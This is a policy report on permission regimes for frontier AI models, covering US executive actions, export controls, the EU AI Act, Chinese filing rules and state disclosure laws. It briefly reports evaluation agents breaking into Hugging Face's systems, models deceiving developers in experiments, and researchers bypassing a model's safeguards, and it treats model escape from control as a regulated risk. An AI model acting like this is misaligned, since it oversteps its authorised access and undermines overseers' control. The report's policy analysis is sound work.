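# Conditions for permitting the deployment of frontier AI models: incident reporting, independent audit and public consent

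## What it means to permit a technology on conditions

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments are deciding whether these companies should need permission to release a new model and, if so, what they should have to do to get and keep that permission. Other industries have long worked this way. A company that wants to sell a new drug, fly passengers in a new type of aircraft or start up a nuclear reactor must first convince a regulator that it is safe to do so. The regulator can refuse, and if it agrees, the company must keep to the conditions it sets.

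### The stages of a model's life

"General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise a legal file and answer questions about chemistry. Developers don't program these abilities in one by one. They run a very large amount of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or "weights", and a training procedure tunes the numbers until the model predicts the data well. The finished model's abilities sometimes surprise its developers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a frontier model as a highly capable general model that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon. The definition uses "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether the model has the dangerous ability.

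They also admitted that their definition is too loose for a statute. Legislators have therefore used measurable criteria instead. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The amount of computation is only a rough proxy for capability. Better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less computation, so a fixed threshold will tend to stop matching the models its drafters had in mind.

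Developers first train the model. The main phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In a second phase, developers refine the raw model, partly by rewarding the outputs they want, and alternate this with testing until they are satisfied with the results. Some of these tests (evaluations) measure what the model can do, and others measure how well its safeguards work. The developer then deploys the model internally, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. After that, the developer may give access to a few outsiders and then to the general public.

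Developers withhold some models from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, only to a consortium of technology companies, as InfoQ reported in *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely that summer. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused part of the model's training for two weeks after agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI then tightened its internal controls, tested Astra, and concluded that with the right tools and access the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity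 functions to a small group of testers first. Two days later Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations would get the model, with paying customers to follow within days.

These stages often overlap. Developers often use a model internally, or try it on hired testers, while they are still working on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make development, testing and deployment harder to separate, and that tests before release predict their behaviour poorly. Some models may never be released, and Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems for themselves. A permit required only for release would not cover those models, and it would not have covered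 the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

One model can also be at two stages at once. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, while Fable 5.2 has added safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. An authority asked to permit the model would have to decide on a combination of weights, safeguards and users.

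That combination keeps changing after release. Customers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data to improve it at a particular task. They can also connect it to a search engine, a calculator or the controls of a computer. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools available. Users have found that just telling a model to reason step by step improves its answers, and years after GPT-3's release, one user found a nonsense word that made it malfunction. Developers also release updates. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, users make these changes out of the developer's sight, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Test results may therefore be poor evidence about what people are running six months later.

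### Permission and its neighbours

In *The Permit Power Revisited*, the legal scholars Biber and Ruhl (2016) define a permit as an agency's discretionary decision, which a court can review, to allow something that a statute otherwise prohibits. The permit lifts the prohibition for one applicant or one class of activity. Several milder arrangements resemble permits, and the example of a café illustrates the difference.

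Suppose a woman wants to open a restaurant. If the town only has a register, she sends in her name and address and can then open. If it imposes a disclosure duty, she must also post a list of allergens and a description of how she keeps the kitchen clean, but nobody has to approve either. If it relies on liability, the town requires nothing from her before she opens, but a customer she poisons can sue her. In all three cases she decides when to open. If the town requires permission, she can't open until an inspector has seen the kitchen and approved it.

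SB 53 is a disclosure law in this sense. Developers must publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they deploy it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), but no official has to approve the report. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that transparency would not be enough and that safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care". President Trump's executive order of June 2026 requires even less. It sets up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models, and one clause disclaims any mandatory licensing or permitting (quoted by the law firm Taft in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

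A bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in November 2026 would require developers to get permission before deployment. As MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to submit their models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review, extendable by another 30 days, and could generally deploy only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Biber and Ruhl place permits on a spectrum from "prohibited until permitted" to "permitted until prohibited". Schemes in which a firm gives notice and proceeds unless the agency moves to stop it are near the second end. If an understaffed agency kept missing its deadlines, the Gottheimer bill could come to work more like these schemes without any change in the law.

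There are three kinds of conditions on a permission. Some require proof before the permission is granted, like the kitchen inspection. Others apply for as long as the café trades, such as keeping a log of fridge temperatures and allowing later inspections. The third kind suspends the permission if a specified event occurs, such as an outbreak of food poisoning.

Legislators have drafted all three for frontier models. Gottheimer's review requires proof beforehand, and because it applies again after a substantial modification, it also partly addresses the problem of models that change. Continuing duties make up much of a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The bill would require developers to publish safety plans, report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and submit to regular review by registered outside evaluators, according to the law firm Baker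 Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act provides for suspension. Companies would report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The effect of a power to suspend depends almost entirely on how drafters word its trigger. Lieu's bill counts only incidents outside structured testing, so the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before he introduced the bill, would apparently not have qualified. Anthropic's draft would let a federal judge halt a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon,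 a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused harm on that scale. The kinds of condition also depend on one another, since a power to suspend is of little use if nobody reports the events that should trigger it.

Permits also have drawbacks. The legal scholar Richard Epstein once called the permit power a "racket" for administrative abuse. Biber and Ruhl, in the longer 2014 version of *The Permit Power Revisited*, grant that the power is vast and ripe for abuse, but they think most of his critique rests on a caricature. Applying for a permit takes lawyers, paperwork and time, and much of that burden is the same for a small firm as for a large one. The process favors established companies, which have been through it before.

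### Being heard and being able to refuse

Consent is agreement by the people exposed to a risk, or by their representatives, without which the activity may not proceed. Public input is weaker, because the decision-maker can overrule it. Suppose the café owner wants tables on the pavement until midnight. If the council invites letters, hears neighbours complain about noise at a meeting, and then decides as it sees fit, the neighbours have given only input. But if the café is on the ground floor of a shared building whose rules require the other owners to agree, the café owner needs their consent and cannot put the tables out if they refuse.

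Ordinary permit systems let the public give input. In Biber and Ruhl's account of the most demanding kind of permit, the agency seeks the public's views at various stages and then issues its own decision, which a court may review. A well-attended hearing can change that decision, but the people who attend cannot veto it.

### Two ways to be wrong

An authority that grants permissions can err by admitting something dangerous or by holding back something useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Better tests reduce both errors, but with the same tests, a stricter standard prevents more dangerous admissions and causes more needless delays.

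A little arithmetic shows where a reviewer ought to draw the line. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the loss from admitting a dangerous one and *D* the loss from holding back a safe one. Admitting the model costs *pH* on average and holding it back costs (1 − *p*)*D*, so the reviewer should admit it when *p* is below *D*/(*H* + *D*). If a dangerous admission is ten times as bad as a needless delay, the cut-off is one in eleven, about 9%. Now suppose that the reviewer feels the whole of the blame for a disaster but only a tenth of the cost of delay. The cut-off falls to about 1%, and the reviewer turns away many models that the public would have been better off having. (The figures are invented.)

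Reviewers usually worry more about approving a dangerous drug than about delaying a useful one. When an approved drug harms patients, they can be identified, and so can the official who signed the approval. The people a delayed drug would have saved mostly never learn that it could have saved them, and they do not testify before legislatures. Some extra caution is still reasonable where a mistake is permanent, as it is with the release of open weights. Where the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can cut off access, so an early mistake does less harm.

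The imbalance may be weaker for frontier models than for drugs. Investigators will often struggle to trace a cyberattack to one model among several, while the developer of a delayed model knows what it is losing and has the means to complain.

### What other technologies can and cannot teach

Drugs are a useful comparison because their makers must produce test evidence before selling them. Permission for aircraft starts early, since in the United States even an experimental one needs a special certificate before it flies. Nuclear reactors show how an authority deals with accidents that are very rare and very large. Driverless cars are the closest case of software that acts among strangers under a permit that an authority can revoke. Genetically modified organisms can spread and reproduce after release, and communities have sometimes had a say in whether to release them. Controls on dangerous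 pathogens begin with possession, since US law requires most people who hold certain agents to register, undergo security checks and accept inspections. Stix and colleagues give most weight to pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides because they think harm from these resembles harm from AI in its speed, its scale and how hard it is to reverse.

Unlike these technologies, a frontier AI model has no single use that a permit reviewer can test. With a drug, the reviewer can check whether it does what it is meant to do, such as lower blood pressure. Anderljung and colleagues call exhaustive testing of frontier models nearly impossible. They point out that the same piece of persuasive writing can be a company memo or propaganda, depending on a context that nobody can see during development.

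Developers also replace models quickly. By early December 2026, Anthropic had followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so a 60-day review would have taken up a sizeable part of each version's time as the newest.

AI models are also easy to copy. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within a week users had posted its weights on several websites. Nobody can copy a reactor this way, although a modified organism that breeds in the wild can spread in much the same way.

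Drugs also differ from frontier models in who bears the risk. The risk of a drug falls mainly on the patient, who has usually chosen to take it, while a cyberattack carried out with a frontier model may harm people who have never used one. Reactors and pathogens can also harm people who had no part in their use, but they are not general-purpose and do not change as rapidly as AI. None of the comparisons fits in every respect.

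People broadly take one of four positions on permission for frontier models. Some think developers should publish what they are doing and pay for the harm they cause, but should not need anyone's permission while the evidence for any stricter rules builds up. Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law*, describes California's approach in similar terms. Others would make release depend on an independent audit, in which an outside body with access to non-public information checks the developer's claims. A third group wants a government agency to approve each model before release, and *Certified Safe* (2024) urges "earnest consideration" of such a regime. The most demanding position is that a developer should not deploy a frontier model unless the people exposed to its risks, or their representatives, have agreed.

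## Who can stop or delay a frontier model's release today

By December 2026 no government had fully adopted any of these positions. In the United States, developers don't need permission to release a model. State laws such as SB 53 require only disclosure, and the federal permit bills have not become law. But in June a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide. The European Union lets developers release a model first and can restrict it afterwards. China comes closest to requiring approval, though the official term for the step is "filing".

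### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced how good Mythos Preview was at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks, 60 days to set up a review scheme. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required them to develop a classified test of cyber skills and design a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model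 early.

Those 30 days come before the planned release to the partners, so the government would usually see a model well before the public does. An earlier, unsigned draft allowed 90 days, according to *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* by the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

The order does not let any agency forbid the release once the 30 days are up, and it sets no penalty for a developer that stays out of the scheme. It also gives developers no enforceable rights, so a company could not rely on it in court to challenge a slow review. The test measures only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, also noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major developers might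 decline to take part, or that the review might be too short to find the risks.

The clause that disclaims licensing covers only its own section, since it begins "nothing in this section". It leaves powers under other laws intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the signing.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a directive that required an export licence before any foreign national could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public earlier that month, with safeguards that passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was the less restricted version for vetted organisations. Before the directive, a US company told senior officials that researchers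 had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to press reports that the law firm Mayer Brown summarised in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The US government's letter directing Anthropic to suspend access gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no way to block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The directive had the effect of a general shutdown without ordering one, as CADE points out in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic objected that no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can bypass, and argued that holding every company to this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

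On 26 June Lutnick restored some access with a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). About 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier that month.

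Fable 5, the version built for the general public, stayed off. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government could check who was using it.

On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic had committed to adding new classifiers, programs that screen requests and block those that look like harmful hacking. For some weeks these would also divert some routine coding work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also committed to giving the government access to models and their safety measures before release, sharing information about misuse and ways around its safeguards, and putting resources into joint safety research. It had also begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to rate how serious a bypass is.

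It is hard to tell whether these commitments were legal conditions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it remained unclear which changes had met Commerce's concerns. An outsider would not know whether a broken promise would allow Commerce to reimpose the controls. The most telling commitment is early access, which the executive order of 2 June had invited developers to offer and which Anthropic had agreed to by the end of the month, in talks about getting its two best models back on sale.

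### A novel use of export law

Commerce relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown. It can set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it can require a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown calls the move unprecedented. If Commerce meant to control the model itself, and not just its weights or source code, it was doing so for the first time. The directive also treated remote use of a model as an export, although Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if Commerce already had the power. The rule on military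 intelligence concerns named specific countries, while the letter covered every foreigner in the world. The firm accepts, however, that the public record supports a finding of risk, because the models can reportedly find and exploit unknown flaws.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. The end of the controls may have left the court with nothing to decide and the legal theory untested. A developer would have difficulty challenging such a letter in any case, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the main federal statute on judicial review of agencies. A challenger therefore has to make the more difficult argument that the department had no authority at all. A developer can also appeal within Commerce, but the appeal goes to an under secretary who works for the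 secretary who signed the letter.

### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June and showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. It received no letter, but the government asked it to start with a smaller release, and OpenAI released the model only to a limited group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, quotes the company's announcement and a post in which chief executive Sam Altman called the change "bad news".

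Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, while Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI kept control of the preview if it only told officials who the partners were, but if it needed their approval, officials were deciding which companies could use an American product. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called the "green light" for a broad launch. The government's request had delayed the general release by about two weeks, without any order that OpenAI could have challenged.

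OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for future releases. The voluntary framework was supposed to provide that process.

### A framework that only participants can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the final version with companies on 4 August. Only companies that take part will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

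The executive order classifies the test of cyber skills but not the framework. A White House official said the administration was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the text was still unpublished. By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The framework was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). No report of its publication seems to have appeared between then and early December.

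The secrecy matters most to those outside the process. A developer that has not joined cannot tell whether its next model will be covered, and a hospital or utility that wants early access cannot find out how to qualify as a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

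The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has no permanent director and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems. According to an Associated Press article that América TeVé carried as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, the administration has renamed the center to fit the president's preferred term, "super intelligence", and asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials there will alter or suppress the center's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention.

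On 29 September six technology companies also signed a one-page accord with the president, committing them to internal controls and outside audits. He described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the commitments made public lets the government stop or delay a model's release.

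### Is this licensing without a statute?

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. It says the administration now sets the standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public gets it, all without authorisation from Congress. It also argues that, after what happened to Anthropic, any developer would treat a government request as an order.

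The think tank worries that a president could use such a power in secret. In its hypothetical examples, he gives the newest model to his own party's campaign before an election but not to the other party's, or delays one company's release to help a competitor in which his family has invested. The think tank also points out that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, after the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models.

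It does not object to the government having the power. It grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It calls for Congress to pass a law letting the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

The administration says it is cooperating with willing companies. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". When Fable 5 returned, the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, praised the government and the private sector for working together as never before. But Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", and a licensing authority does the same thing when it approves a product before it can go back on sale.

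The think tank's description is almost literally true of Anthropic, which needed a licence and did not have one. It fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI could lawfully have launched anyway. The government's response can only be guessed at, but OpenAI had good reason to be careful after Anthropic lost two models a fortnight earlier. The claim that a standing *system* exists rests mainly on these two cases from one month. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has become routine.

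An American developer today also faces official discretion with no published standard and little prospect of review. Ordinary permits are more tolerable to applicants because they offer these protections, so a formal licensing law might well leave the developer better off.

### The European Union: release first, restrict later

Anthropic responded to the American directive by cutting off everyone, so Europe also lost access to the two models. European authorities had no part in that decision. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) does not require official approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale.

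The Act instead requires developers to notify regulators and keep records. Article 51 presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will, which can be well before release. Article 53 requires the developer to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models. Article 55 adds duties to test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

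Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories promise to give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market. The office can ask questions about the report, but the developer doesn't have to wait for the office's response before releasing the model.

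The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. If a developer's documents leave doubts, the AI Office can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request. It can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

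The procedure allows an agreement like the one Anthropic made in June. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision, so the developer would know exactly what it had promised and to whom.

A developer would also have clearer rights under the EU AI Act, which borrows its safeguards from EU product law. The Commission must give reasons for its decision and, except in urgent cases, hear the developer first. The developer can challenge a binding decision before the EU's General Court within two months, but the decision stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it.

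The main weakness of the European approach is that it is slow. A developer that replaces its models every few months could easily retire one before the Commission finishes requesting documents, evaluating the model and holding a dialogue with the developer. A recall of an open-weight model would come too late to retrieve copies already downloaded. The Act also largely excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has no obvious way to stop a dangerous model from being released.

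### China: a filing that works like a permit

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other departments issued in 2023. Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

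Article 17 of the final measures is worded more softly than the first draft, which would have required providers to submit an assessment to the CAC before offering a service. The final article mentions neither approval nor a time limit. But the assessment must follow 2018 rules that require the provider to submit its report before the service goes online. In practice, companies wait until the filing is complete. Baidu, for example, waited for official clearance before opening Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, two weeks after the measures took effect.

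The provider does much of the testing itself, following TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that became the basis of a national standard. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, draws a sample of at least 1,000 and must find at least 90% of the model's answers acceptable. It also has to show that the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The provider sends its results to the local office of the CAC, which examines them before the central authority completes the filing. The service then gets a number, which apps built on it have to display. By the end of 2024 the CAC had listed 302 services.

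Most of the 31 risks concern what a model writes, starting with content that undermines state power or "core socialist values". Others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. The American test, by contrast, measures cyber skills. A model could pass the question bank and still be very good at breaking into computer networks, because the questions mostly test its answers rather than what it can do with tools.

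The measures also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that use a model without offering it to the public, so internal deployment needs no filing. A developer that releases open weights may not be providing a "service", in which case the filing would cover its chatbot but not downloaded copies of the model.

The authorities can order a provider to correct violations and can suspend a service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. They can also block foreign services that break the rules. The measures don't mention appeals. Under China's general administrative law, a company can ask for reconsideration within 60 days or go to court within six months, but those remedies work best against a formal decision. If the authorities respond to an application with more questions, the provider may have no refusal to appeal.

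Few other countries could do much to control a release. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writers came mainly from Chinese institutions, examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks, limiting permissions and controlling deployment.

The table sets out the position in early December 2026.

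| Who | What it can do | On what ground | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies under Executive Order 14409 | Examine a model for up to 30 days if the developer agrees; cannot forbid release | Cyber skills above a classified threshold | None in the order; the developer can decline to take part |
| US government, by informal request | Ask a developer to limit or delay a launch, as with GPT-5.6 | No legal ground stated | None; the developer can refuse at its own risk |
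| US Commerce Department | Require an export licence for access by foreign nationals | Emerging technology essential to national security; risk of use by foreign military intelligence | An under secretary in the same department; narrow grounds in federal court |
| European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model, in practice after release | Breach of the AI Act's duties, or a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | Normally a hearing beforehand; the EU's General Court |
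| Cyberspace Administration of China | Hold up a filing before launch; suspend a public service or block a foreign one | Failure to meet content and security rules | Administrative reconsideration or the courts, if there is a formal decision |

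## The case for disclosure and liability without prior permission

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to disclose what they are doing but let them decide whether to release a model. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ordinary liability is supposed to cover what these requirements do not.

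### Why not require permission?

A licensing authority needs a standard for deciding which models require a licence, and the obvious one, the amount of computation used in training, has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed safety duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it uses more computation after a user asks a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think the bill would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. SB 1047 did not create a licence, but a licensing law drafted that year would probably have used the same threshold and missed the same model.

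Legislators could instead name the dangerous abilities in law, but researchers still disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them. For example, models have deceived their developers in some experiments, and researchers disagree about whether this predicts how models behave in ordinary use. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if legal duties begin only when a developer finds a dangerous property, the developer has a reason not to look. A licence requirement could give developers a similar reason, unless the licensing authority knew which tests to demand.

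Established companies have an advantage in any permit process, and opponents of licensing also worry that officials may favour some applicants over others. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the government's dealings with Anthropic show how open-ended executive power invites abuse. That is a fair description of the summer of 2026, but officials then were working without a licensing statute. A statute could leave them less room for favouritism, though perhaps still too much.

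Delay also does harm. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, a 60-day review leaves those flaws unrepaired for 60 more days, while attackers use whatever other models they have. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that if dangerous abilities spread to many cheaper models, society's defences will probably depend on the broad deployment of frontier ones. Delay could also lead to deaths by slowing medical research, but the number is hard to estimate because a drug discovered a month earlier still has to go through trials. The defence argument is stronger, though it mostly supports giving defenders early access, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5.

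The best argument for starting with disclosure is probably that it produces the evidence for later rules. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Under the law, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to change the definitions of the models and companies it covers. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the serious incidents it has reviewed. But this argument for waiting weakens if the evidence is slow to arrive or if the first clear evidence is a disaster.

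### What California and New York require

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, use the same two thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, together with its affiliates.

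Every frontier developer must publish a report at deployment that gives the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

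Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework has to explain:

- how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, and what safeguards it then applies;
- how it reviews those safeguards before it releases the model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses outside assessors and draws on national, international and industry standards;
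- how it protects unreleased weights from theft and responds to serious incidents;
- how it manages the risks of internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight;
- how it makes sure that staff follow these procedures, and when it will update them.

Legislators left the content of the frameworks to the companies. A developer may set a high danger threshold and still comply, but it risks a fine if it doesn't follow what it wrote. This gives its lawyers a reason to write vague promises, which are hard to break. New York's drafters may have seen this problem, since New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California asks only how they approach it. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, considers the required frameworks and reports otherwise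 identical.

Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish if they describe the reason and keep the full text for five years. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are confidential, but they give officials some information about models that a company never releases.

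One clause of the RAISE Act creates a register, in the terms of the café example, though it resembles a permit requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the clause lists no ground for rejecting a complete statement because the model is dangerous. An earlier version of the act would have barred releases that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted while the bill was awaiting the governor's decision, but the final text has no such ban.

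Illinois closely copied the other two states' laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), though it will also require outside audits.

### Protection for employees

Officials who rely on a company's own account of its risks need a way to learn when that account is false. The California Legislature responded by giving special protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists.

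Large developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report every month, and brief officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company need not share it with that director. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The court can award a successful employee legal fees and can stop the retaliation while the case continues.

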